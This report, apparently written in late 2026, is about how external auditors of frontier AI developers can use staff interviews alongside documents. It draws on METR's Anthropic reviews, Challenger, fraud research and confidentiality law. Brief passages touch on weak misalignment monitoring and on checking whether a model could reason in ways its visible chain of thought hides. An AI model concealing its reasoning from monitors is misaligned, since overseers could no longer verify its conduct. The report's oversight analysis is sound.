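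In its November 5 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

A reader with permission to see both versions of the report could have found much of this, including the difference in confidence, without speaking to anyone. METR also relied heavily on data to estimate that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

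Staff were more useful for explaining how the work was changing. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. They also described signs that this could change soon. Benchmark scores can't easily show how people divide the work between themselves and a model, or what they expect to hand over next.

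The same workforce gave much less useful answers when asked to quantify its own productivity. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's speedup does not translate directly into faster progress for the company. An auditor will generally learn more by asking staff what they did last week than how much faster they have become.

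Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the 15 or so interviews contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

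METR reviewed another part of the same August report using only Anthropic's internal version of the document, which allows a rough comparison. Although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their review relatively lightweight, they found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

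So a document-only review can be quite critical if the documents are candid. The comparison doesn't show how much interviews add, because the two reviews covered different subjects and the longer one also had much more data. More systematic research hasn't measured this either. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how access to a model's internals, the number of queries and computing power affect an audit's accuracy. They found that an auditor can sometimes make up for less of one with more of another. They did not test interviews, and left documentation and logs to later work.

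### The Challenger engineers

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned NASA in a teleconference that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints might fail in the cold. Thiokol at first recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight.

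NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, overruled their engineers, and returned to recommend launching. Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed a one-page recommendation and faxed it to NASA. The page presented its technical points as an engineering assessment and did not indicate that the company's engineers still objected.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident heard about the objections from the people involved. At a closed hearing on February 10, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the commissioners that the company had first recommended against launching. He had refused to sign the later recommendation to launch. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers then testified about the argument on the call and the managers' discussion during the break. In its 1986 report, the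 commission concluded that the officials who made the final launch decision had not known about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition.

Some of the warning was on paper. The engineers had prepared charts for the call, and six months earlier Boisjoly had written a memo warning that an O-ring failure could cost lives. Investigators with every relevant file could have found both, but the files would have been much less clear about what happened to the objection. Witnesses described how a senior manager, Jerald Mason, told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, the kind of remark people rarely write in a launch recommendation.

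AI developers also reduce internal arguments to a short approved statement, as Anthropic did when it reported that none of its 16 respondents thought the threshold had been met. An auditor who reads only that statement can't tell whether everyone agreed from the start or some people were persuaded later. That doesn't mean Anthropic's follow-up resembled the pressure on Thiokol's engineers.

The commission questioned witnesses after a fatal accident, when it knew which component had failed and which meeting to ask about. An auditor who had visited Thiokol a week before the accident might have asked about something else. Routine interviews are most likely to uncover dissent if the auditor asks everyone whether they disagreed with the conclusion, without waiting for a reason to suspect it.

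### Facebook's privacy assessments

A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, required Facebook to have an independent professional assess its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers did the assessments. For the period from February 2015 to February 2017, the firm gave its opinion on a written assertion by Facebook's management that the program met the settlement's requirements. It concluded that the privacy controls were working effectively.

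During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned from press reports that an app developer had passed user data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. When the public heard the full story in 2018, the favorable assessment looked much less reassuring. An assessment that starts from management's description can show that the company follows its own procedures without showing whether those procedures protect anyone.

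After a further settlement in 2019, the FTC imposed a new order that prohibits the assessor from basing any finding on management's assertions alone. The order requires independent fact-gathering, sampling and testing. The assessor must also identify the evidence for its findings, and that evidence can include interviews.

This warning applies to interviews as well as documents. An auditor who interviews only senior managers, or only people the company has chosen and briefed, may just hear the management assertion repeated. METR's plan to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the official answers was a better design, though an auditor would still have to compare what they said with the records.

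### Which method suits which fact

The table shows what each method does best, judging by these cases. It assumes that the auditor has access to internal records, which show much more than published reports alone, and that staff answer honestly, though those who fear for their jobs may not.

| What the auditor wants to know | Document-only review | Questioning staff |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and dates | Usually the better method, because logs are more reliable than memory and another person can check them | Helps to explain odd results, missing files or unclear labels |
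| Tests not run | Can reveal a gap if the auditor has the original test plan or a candid internal critique | Usually better when nobody recorded the decision, since staff can describe what they considered and dropped |
| Dissent | Shows objections that someone wrote down and the company kept, such as comments on a draft | Usually better for objections that people made aloud, withdrew or never sent |
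| Reasons for a judgement | Shows the official reasons, often after several rounds of editing | Better for finding out which reasons mattered and what would have changed the decision, though people may rationalize afterwards |
| Pressure on staff | Can show leading survey questions, tight deadlines or messages from managers | Usually better, especially in private, because people tend to apply pressure in conversation |

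## How far can an auditor trust what staff say?

An employee can mislead an auditor without lying. The engineer who ran a test may have misunderstood how it worked, or may be describing an earlier version. People can also be wrong about their own daily work. The software developers in METR's trial, for example, wrongly thought AI had made them faster. If a whole team shares a mistake, an auditor who interviews several members will hear the same wrong answer from each.

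Hindsight also distorts memory, since people who know how a decision turned out tend to remember having expected it. An engineer who only suspected in August 2026 that OpenAI's Astra had met the Critical threshold might sincerely remember in October that they had been certain. After an uneventful release, people may just as easily forget their doubts. Interviewing people soon after the decision helps, as does comparing their answers with forecasts and messages they wrote before anyone knew the outcome.

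### Why employees hold back

Employees who know the right answer may still not give it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, call this self-censorship and trace it to psychological, organizational and legal causes.

Some employees fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, and others expect that speaking up won't change anything. An insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* expected that using official reporting channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Nobody has good figures on how common this fear is at frontier developers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is surveying employees at six of them and plans to publish a report.

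Money and loyalty may matter as much as fear. Employees who own shares in a developer can gain from a successful release. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which people acted dishonestly together when they shared the rewards, and suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect. An engineer may also want to protect a teammate who took a shortcut, or believe that a damaging audit would only help a less careful competitor.

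Financial auditors face a similar problem when they rely on a company's own specialist. *AS 1105*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board standard for auditors of US public companies, requires them to assess whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgment, for example through employment or ownership. The more influence the company has, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence should be. An AI company would have a high degree of influence over evaluation staff who are paid by it and own its shares.

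Staff may hold back because they worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. The company also faces a legal risk. If an interview reveals that it knew about a potential harm and did not respond, that could help to establish negligence in a later court case.

Homewood and colleagues suggest several remedies: anonymous surveys, private interviews that staff can believe are anonymous, protection for whistleblowers, a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements cover, and bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. Most of these ideas come from other industries, so their effect at a frontier developer is uncertain. Explaining what staff may discuss takes almost no effort, and a company would find it hard to justify refusing. Anonymity is harder to provide. If only four people know that a team stopped a test early, mentioning it in the audit report narrows the source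 to those four. Bonuses could backfire, because an employee who is paid for compliance has one more reason to hide a failure.

Reading internal messages does not solve the problem, because staff who know a reviewer will see their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. Private interviews have some promise, because Homewood and colleagues cite evidence from other fields that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management.

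### Telling lies from honest answers

An auditor should not expect to notice when someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

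Police officers, judges and psychologists are no better on average than students at detecting lies, and confident people are no more accurate than hesitant ones. Schell Leugers and colleagues (2026) surveyed police investigators across Europe and found that those in every country except Norway significantly overestimated their ability to detect lies. Police have done somewhat better with recordings of real suspects, reaching about 65% accuracy in some studies, but that is still far too low to support an audit finding.

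These experiments usually contain equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the effects of this balance. Lies are probably much rarer in an audit, which makes suspicion even less reliable. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are lies and the auditor is as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's average judge. The auditor would suspect about five of the lies and about 35 of the 90 honest answers, so nearly nine in ten suspicions would be wrong.

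An auditor has advantages over someone watching a stranger on video, including knowledge of the subject and time to check. One experiment suggests how to use them. In it, 82 police trainees interviewed 82 mock suspects, some of whom were lying. Trainees who had learned to use the evidence strategically judged 85.4% of their suspects correctly, against 56.1% for those who had not. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when they faced a trained interviewer, which gave the interviewer a better clue than the suspect's manner.

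*Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains that an interviewer who reveals the evidence at the start gives a guilty suspect the chance to build a story around it. Suppose an auditor has a log that shows three restarts during a cybersecurity test. The auditor could ask the engineer to describe the whole run, then ask whether anything interrupted it, and only then show the log. An engineer who wanted to hide the restarts would have to decide whether to mention them without knowing what the auditor had seen.

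The 85% figure is unlikely to carry over to AI companies. The suspects were role-playing, and the interviewers had evidence directly relevant to the lie. An AI auditor usually gets its evidence from the developer, so the engineer may know which files the auditor has. An honest engineer could also have forgotten the restarts, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate further, and the auditor should give the engineer a chance to explain it. The method also doesn't help with sincere mistakes, which are probably more common in evaluations than lies.

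### Asking in person

Auditors sometimes fail to get good answers because they avoid asking. Bennett and Hatfield (2013) tested this in an experiment that the International Federation of Accountants describes in *The Impact of the Social Mismatch between Young Staff Auditors*. Graduate students who had worked in public accounting played junior auditors, who had to resolve discrepancies between a client's records and its customers' replies. They could choose whether to ask for help from the client's controller, the manager in charge of its accounts, who was played by an accounting professional.

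When the controller was similar to them in age and experience, 83% of the students chose a face-to-face meeting. When the controller was older and more experienced, only 35% did. It made no difference whether the older controller tried to intimidate them. Among students who could email the older controller instead, 69% asked for more evidence. The reluctant students collected less evidence and often wrote vague notes, so a reviewer would struggle to spot the missing evidence.

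The age gap may not exist in AI auditing, where the auditor can easily be older than the engineer. But the engineer probably still knows more, having worked with the developer's systems for months when the auditor may have arrived only last week. The experiment may also exaggerate how often auditors avoid meetings. *The Role of Communication Mode in Auditor-Client Interactions* (2020) surveyed junior auditors and found that most preferred to meet clients face to face, although they used email about as much as face-to-face meetings.

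Email makes it easier for auditors to ask questions but seems to produce more biased answers. *The Effects of an Auditor's Communication Mode and Professional Tone*, by Saiewitz and Kida, reports an experiment in which experienced business professionals responded to an auditor's request about a possible accounting adjustment. Those asked by email gave answers that favored the client's position more than those asked by audio or video did. A less professional tone from the auditor also made the answers more biased. Clients surveyed for *Email versus In-Person Audit Inquiry* said that email let them craft a response more carefully to support their company's position. They also expected an auditor to challenge an aggressive answer more quickly in person.

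Companies can shape written answers, which is a weakness of the questionnaires METR has used with developers and of the formal statements Apollo needs from OpenAI before it can publish what employees say. Companies can also coach staff for interviews, but coaching helps them less when the auditor asks to see the test files and goes through them with the engineer. Junior auditors could bring a senior colleague, as IFAC suggests, and afterwards send the engineer a written summary to correct.

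### How fraud comes to light

Research on fraud offers better data on what employees know and auditors miss. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, mostly of people defrauding their employers. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, management review 13% and external audit about 2%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so they helped uncover roughly a quarter of all cases.

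Employees exposed a smaller share of frauds in a study of large companies. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light. Employees accounted for 17% of the cases, auditors for 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, for 7%. The true share for employees may be higher, because if an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist, the researchers would have credited the journalist.

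Both samples leave out frauds that nobody discovered. The low figure for external auditors in the ACFE report is also partly due to what they look for, since the median loss of $104,000 would be too small to affect a large company's accounts. Auditors can also improve. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, their share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new US standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud.

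Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to reveal fraud. US law gives people who report fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where such rewards are more likely, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. Employees also had reason to be afraid of speaking up. Among the cases with a named employee, 82% involved an allegation that the employee was fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

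The percentages don't apply directly to AI evaluations. An employee who sees a false invoice can usually tell that something is wrong, while a weak attempt at elicitation may look like ordinary work under a deadline. The people in these studies also mostly volunteered what they knew, so the figures don't show that an interview would have drawn it out of them. But in AI evaluations too, employees learn about problems simply by doing their work, while an outsider has to search for them. An auditor should therefore give staff a private way to get in touch after the interviews. The auditor may also want to ask managers what concerns people have brought to them, since ACFE found that whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor.

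### The odds of finding someone who knows

Suppose that 40 people worked on an evaluation and four of them know about a serious flaw. An auditor who interviews one person at random has a 10% chance of reaching someone who knows. For more interviews, the formula is:

P(reach) = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of staff, K the number who know of the flaw, n the number of interviews, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b people from a group of a. The fraction is the chance that no interviewee knows of the flaw. With ten interviews it is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 0.30, so the auditor has about a 70% chance of interviewing at least one of the four who know.

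That person also has to speak up. If each person who knows does so with probability s, independently of the others, the formula becomes:

P(hear) = 1 − Σ P(k) × (1 − s)^k

P(k) is the chance that exactly k of the interviewees know about the flaw, and the sum runs over every possible k. For k from zero to four, those chances are about 0.300, 0.444, 0.214, 0.039 and 0.002. If each person who knows speaks up half the time, the auditor hears nothing about the flaw with probability 0.300 + 0.444/2 + 0.214/4 + 0.039/8 + 0.002/16, or about 0.58. The chance of hearing about it is therefore 42% with ten interviews and 5% with one. The 42% is more than half of the 70% chance that at least one interviewee knows, because the auditor sometimes reaches two or more people who know.

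Who an auditor interviews can matter more than how many people they interview. In the table, the four people who know all belong to the ten-person team that ran the test, and each speaks up half the time.

| Who the auditor interviews | Chance of reaching someone who knows | Chance of hearing about the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One person at random from all 40 | 10% | 5% |
| Ten people at random from all 40 | 70% | 42% |
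| One person at random from the testing team | 40% | 20% |
| Five people at random from the testing team | 98% | 71% |
| The whole testing team | 100% | 94% |
| Ten people at random from a company list of 20 that includes one of the four | 50% | 25% |
| Any number of people from a company list that leaves out all four | 0% | 0% |

Five interviews with the right team are much better than ten with randomly chosen staff. But the auditor has to know which team to choose, and ten interviews with senior managers would not uncover a flaw that no manager knew about. A company could produce the result in the last row of the table without bad intentions, simply by offering its most senior or articulate people.

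Choosing interviewees by role also limits what the auditor can conclude. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor who tests specific items because they look important or risky cannot project the results to the untested items. Similarly, if three of five engineers on one team complain of pressure, the auditor can infer little about how many of the other 35 employees feel the same. An auditor with time for ten interviews might choose seven people by role and draw the other three at random from the full staff list.

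The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that people decide independently whether to speak. Four members of one team may have the same manager and the same reason to keep quiet. If they are equally likely to all speak or all stay silent, the chance that interviewing the whole team reveals the flaw falls from 94% to 50%. Fear can lower the chance further. If each person decides independently but has only a 10% chance of speaking up, ten random interviews reveal the flaw only about 10% of the time.

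Hearing nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose an auditor initially puts the chance of a flaw like this one at 20%, and each person who knows about it speaks up half the time. After ten random interviews in which nobody mentions the flaw, that chance should fall only to about 13%. After a single interview, like the one METR managed to hold at Anthropic in 2025, it would fall to about 19%.

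### Why financial auditors don't accept answers alone

In auditing, "inquiry" means asking people for information, orally or in writing. Under PCAOB rules, inquiry of company personnel "by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to support a conclusion that a control (a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors) works. The people answering are often those whose work the auditor is checking, so a mistake or bias in the work is likely to reappear in their answers. More interviews don't necessarily fix this, because under the same rules, more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality.

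A signature has similar limits as evidence. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US accounting industry body, warns that checking a sign-off provides, by itself, little or no evidence that a review was effective. The auditor should look at what the reviewer did to find and investigate problems. When Anthropic's chief executive approves a Risk Report, an auditor would want to know which claims they questioned and what staff did in response.

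PCAOB rules list other procedures that an auditor can combine with inquiry, and most have an equivalent in AI evaluation. Suppose an engineer tells an auditor that the team ran every cybersecurity task with its best scaffolding. The auditor can compare the task list in the test plan with the logs, check the configuration files, recalculate the score from the raw outputs, and repeat a sample of the runs. If an outside company helped with the testing, the auditor can ask that company directly, since evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the developer.

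An auditor can use drafts to check what staff say about their opinions. If an early draft of the Capabilities Report described the elicitation as limited and the final version did not, the auditor can ask who removed the sentence and why. It should ask the person who wrote the sentence the same question separately, because two witnesses who have already agreed on an explanation provide little more evidence than one.

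When sources conflict, the auditor has to find out why rather than assume that the documents are right. Fraudsters created false electronic files in 28% of ACFE's cases, and only 11% of the cases involved no concealment. Those figures come from known frauds and aren't evidence that AI developers forge their logs, but an incomplete export could mislead an auditor just as badly. Retrieving the logs directly from the developer's systems is better than receiving a copy. Even then, Brundage and colleagues concede that a high-assurance audit could miss extremely sophisticated deception involving tampering with the monitoring systems or collusion between several parties. Penalties for misleading an auditor may deter some of this deception, but they don't make it easier to detect.

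An auditor can ask a bank to confirm a company's cash balance, but some of the most important claims about AI can't be confirmed this way. For example, no outside record shows whether staff tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. The closest substitute is for the auditor to test the model again with better tools or more attempts. If the score rises sharply, the original effort was inadequate, whatever the staff believed. If it doesn't, their judgment looks more credible, although a third team might still do better. An auditor who lacks the access or computing power for such a test can still report what the staff think, but should label it as the staff's opinion.

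## What does confidentiality stop staff from telling an auditor?

An engineer may have promised the company not to describe a test, and the auditor may have separately promised not to repeat what the engineer says. The company can lift one restriction and keep the other. During the 2025 review of its sabotage report, Anthropic gave METR its answers to the assurance checklist and let METR interview staff, but METR could not publish the answers. For most of the assumptions, readers still don't know whether Anthropic confirmed them. The reverse arrangement would be worse, because an auditor free to publish anything would learn little if staff could not talk to it.

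The table shows what each barrier mainly restricts and who can lift it.

| Barrier | What it mainly restricts | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee confidentiality agreement | What staff may tell the auditor | The company |
| Trade-secret law | Both, but especially publication | The owner of the secret, usually the company but sometimes a supplier |
| Customer data | Both | The customer or the people the data describes; the company can often remove identifying details |
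| Legal privilege | What staff may tell the auditor about communications with lawyers | The company, at some cost in later lawsuits |
| Classified information | Both | The government |
| Auditor's non-disclosure agreement | What the auditor may publish or pass on | The company |

### Employment agreements and trade secrets

Technology companies normally have new employees sign a confidentiality agreement. It typically covers anything non-public they learn at work, which would include almost every detail of an unpublished evaluation. But the employee makes this promise to the company, and the company can release them from it.

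The release from confidentiality should be in writing and name the auditor and the permitted subjects. Otherwise the engineer has to guess the limits during the interview and could lose their job for guessing wrong. The worry is realistic because OpenAI dismissed three employees around the start of October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

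Trade-secret law also limits what staff can disclose. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. An employee who reveals one without permission can be sued, and deliberate theft can be a crime. But the owner can consent to a disclosure, and telling an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality doesn't normally end the information's legal protection, though publishing it would. Trade-secret law is therefore a fairly weak reason for keeping information from an auditor and a much stronger one for keeping it out of the auditor's report.

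Companies reasonably fear leaks, since an auditor who has learned how a rival trains its models can't forget it. A developer may also need consent from a chip supplier or data vendor before its staff can discuss information that firm shared in confidence.

### Customer data and government secrets

A developer can't waive its customers' confidentiality. It has usually promised them confidentiality by contract, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also protect the people whose information appears in the data. Anthropic's current agreement with METR excludes customer data.

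An auditor often doesn't need identifying details. An employee who investigated an attempt to misuse a model could leave out the customer's name and still explain how the company noticed the attempt and how long it took to respond. This won't always work, because an unusual attack may identify the victim even without a name. Some customer contracts let a developer share data with contractors under the same protections, which may give an auditor another way to get the details.

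The rules on classified information are much stricter. In the United States, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a specific need to know to see it. A company can't grant any of these itself, and an employee who discloses classified information to an uncleared auditor may be committing a crime. These rules affect some safety evaluations. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, and Anthropic has not published the results. An auditor with the right clearance could examine such work, but would need the government's approval before sharing even a general conclusion.

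Other information is unclassified but still dangerous, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards or a weakness in the company's network. The company can share this information if it chooses. It has good reason to limit how many people see the details and to keep them out of a public report, but not to hide them from an auditor assessing those safeguards.

### What staff have told the company's lawyers

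*Upjohn Co. v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1981, is the leading US case on how legal privilege applies to what a company's staff tell its lawyers.

In 1976, outside accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the drug manufacturer Upjohn had made payments to government officials to win business. Upjohn's lawyers sent questionnaires to managers abroad, then interviewed them and 33 other employees. The Internal Revenue Service demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes. A lower court had limited attorney-client privilege to the senior people who would act on the legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees often have the information that a company's lawyers need.

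The ruling protects what employees told the lawyers, but not the underlying facts. The court pointed out that the IRS could question the employees itself and had already interviewed about 25 of them. So if an engineer told a company lawyer that a test had failed, privilege doesn't stop the engineer from telling an auditor that the test failed. But the engineer can't tell the auditor what they said to the lawyer or what the lawyer replied.

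English law gives less protection. Since the Court of Appeal's 2003 decision in *Three Rivers (No 5)*, only employees whom the company has authorized to seek legal advice count as the lawyer's client for this purpose. Notes of interviews with other staff may be unprotected unless the lawyers made them for a lawsuit. This could matter for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

Attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, so an employee can't waive it. US lawyers usually explain this at the start of an internal interview, in a statement called an Upjohn warning. The company can waive the privilege, but most US federal appeals courts hold that if it shows privileged communications to one outsider, it loses the privilege against everyone, including people who are suing it. Documents that lawyers prepare for litigation have stronger protection. In 2010, the federal appeals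 court in Washington, DC, let Dow Chemical keep that protection for material it had shown to its financial auditor, Deloitte. Courts might treat material shown to an AI auditor the same way, but a cautious company is unlikely to rely on that.

The auditor's best approach is to ask about events rather than legal advice. This is harder when lawyers lead an incident investigation, because the fullest early account may be in their notes and staff may not know which parts they can repeat. The company could have someone outside the legal team write a factual timeline for the auditor. Its lawyers may object, since people who later sue the company could probably obtain the timeline too.

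### After people leave

Former employees can be very useful witnesses because the company no longer controls their pay or promotion. But their confidentiality agreements usually continue after they leave, and some companies have asked departing employees for further promises.

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Those who signed could not disclose that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance, had refused to sign, although the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by a non-disclosure agreement, which covers confidential facts whether or not they are flattering. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even a criticism based entirely on public information.

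Within days of the report, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. It also released former employees from existing clauses, except where the clause bound both sides. Anthropic had used such clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. These changes made it easier for former staff to criticize the companies, but did not free them to reveal confidential information.

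David Robinson's departure from OpenAI in 2026 illustrates the difference. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch. He announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, saying the company fell short of the care he believed was needed, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. In his first interview afterwards, he said OpenAI had kept training and deploying the dangerous models it had warned about in its own publications, as Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

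In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), the transcript of an NPR interview, Robinson mostly criticizes culture and pace. He compares AI development with aviation and nuclear power, where one person's mistake should not cause a disaster. OpenAI's old exit terms would have forbidden this kind of criticism. Robinson does not accuse OpenAI of misreporting a particular evaluation or discuss the terms on which he left. Confidentiality may have stopped him from making such an accusation, or he may have had none to make.

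An auditor could ask the person who led the writing of the reports which doubts staff had removed from drafts, but he would probably need OpenAI's permission to answer. A waiver that covers only current staff would not include him, because he no longer works there.

### What the auditor may publish

A mutual non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic check METR's 2025 review of its sabotage report before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would look for leaks rather than approve the conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. METR considered this arrangement reasonable because the material was sensitive. A less friendly company could have used the same right to delay the review or argue about its tone.

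Confidentiality agreements can also keep auditors from sharing findings with each other. Apollo Research had tested an early version of Opus 4, and METR received permission to talk to Apollo about what it had seen. Without such permission, two evaluators could each have part of the evidence and be unable to combine it.

Evaluators also set their own confidentiality rules. METR reported that, as of February 2026, it sorted information into six confidentiality levels and referred to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". Its staff practiced answering sensitive questions, and under its policy they were not to comment on developers based on non-public information. Developers would probably trust METR less without such rules, but the rules also mean that little reaches the public outside METR's official reports.

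Auditors need some secrecy from the company too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators without privacy may struggle to convince others that their work is independent. For instance, a company that knows the interview questions in advance can prepare its staff.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with evaluators over how much the evaluators could publish. Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets. By October 8, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have softened.

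Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

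Reuters also saw a contract whose terms can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask contractors to agree to this. The effect depends on how the contract defines "confidential". If the word covers everything non-public, the auditor may be able to publish its conclusion but almost none of the reasons. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government page, proposes instead that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and, where feasible, give enough detail for others to repeat an evaluation.

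The companies also discussed having their employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The first measure might prevent some leaks, but would also discourage staff from speaking candidly. The second would limit the spread of secrets, but would make experienced evaluators even scarcer. METR later reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company seems to have insisted that a whole organization work only with it, though they may still restrict individuals.

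More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in which evaluators asked for independent control of their findings. The White House Accord does not specify how independent reviews should work, so in practice each contract settles who controls the findings. Under the November terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

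An auditor can make redactions easier to accept by judging them publicly. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to assess the scope of its redactions, the reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found that only a few redacted details were important to its assessment: how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold them. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared the computing estimate with the outside reviewers.

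### Five questions for an engineer

If an auditor interviews the engineer who ran a cybersecurity evaluation, the company could lift some confidentiality restrictions with a written waiver. It could also allow on-site review, where the auditor reads material on the company's premises without taking copies. For the most sensitive material, it could use a cleared intermediary, someone who has a security clearance or is trusted by both sides, to examine the material and give the auditor a limited answer.

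The auditor first asks an engineer how many attempts the model had at each task. The main barrier to an answer is the engineer's confidentiality agreement, which the company can waive with one sentence. The auditor should also insist on publishing the number of attempts, because a score means little without it. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The company would struggle to show that the number of attempts is a valuable trade secret, although the software that managed them might be one.

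The auditor next asks which tests the team dropped. The same waiver covers most of the answer, but some tests may contain working attack methods or belong to a contractor. The auditor could read the full list on site and publish only how many tests the team dropped and why. If a government agency supplied a classified test, the engineer may not be allowed to describe it. An intermediary with a security clearance could check whether the team had a good reason to drop it and ask the agency what they may report.

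Questions about the model's architecture face the strongest trade-secret objection, and Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes the subject. But the auditor may not need the whole design. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next. A model that did might be able to reason in ways its written chain of thought doesn't show. The engineer could answer that narrower question under a waiver, and an intermediary could check the answer against the design documents without giving the auditor a copy.

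When the auditor asks what the company's lawyers advised, the engineer should decline to answer, and the company would usually be unwise to waive privilege. Letting the auditor read the advice on site raises the same problem because it discloses the advice, and showing it to an intermediary who answers to the auditor could too. The auditor can still ask what the team did, when it did it and who made the decision.

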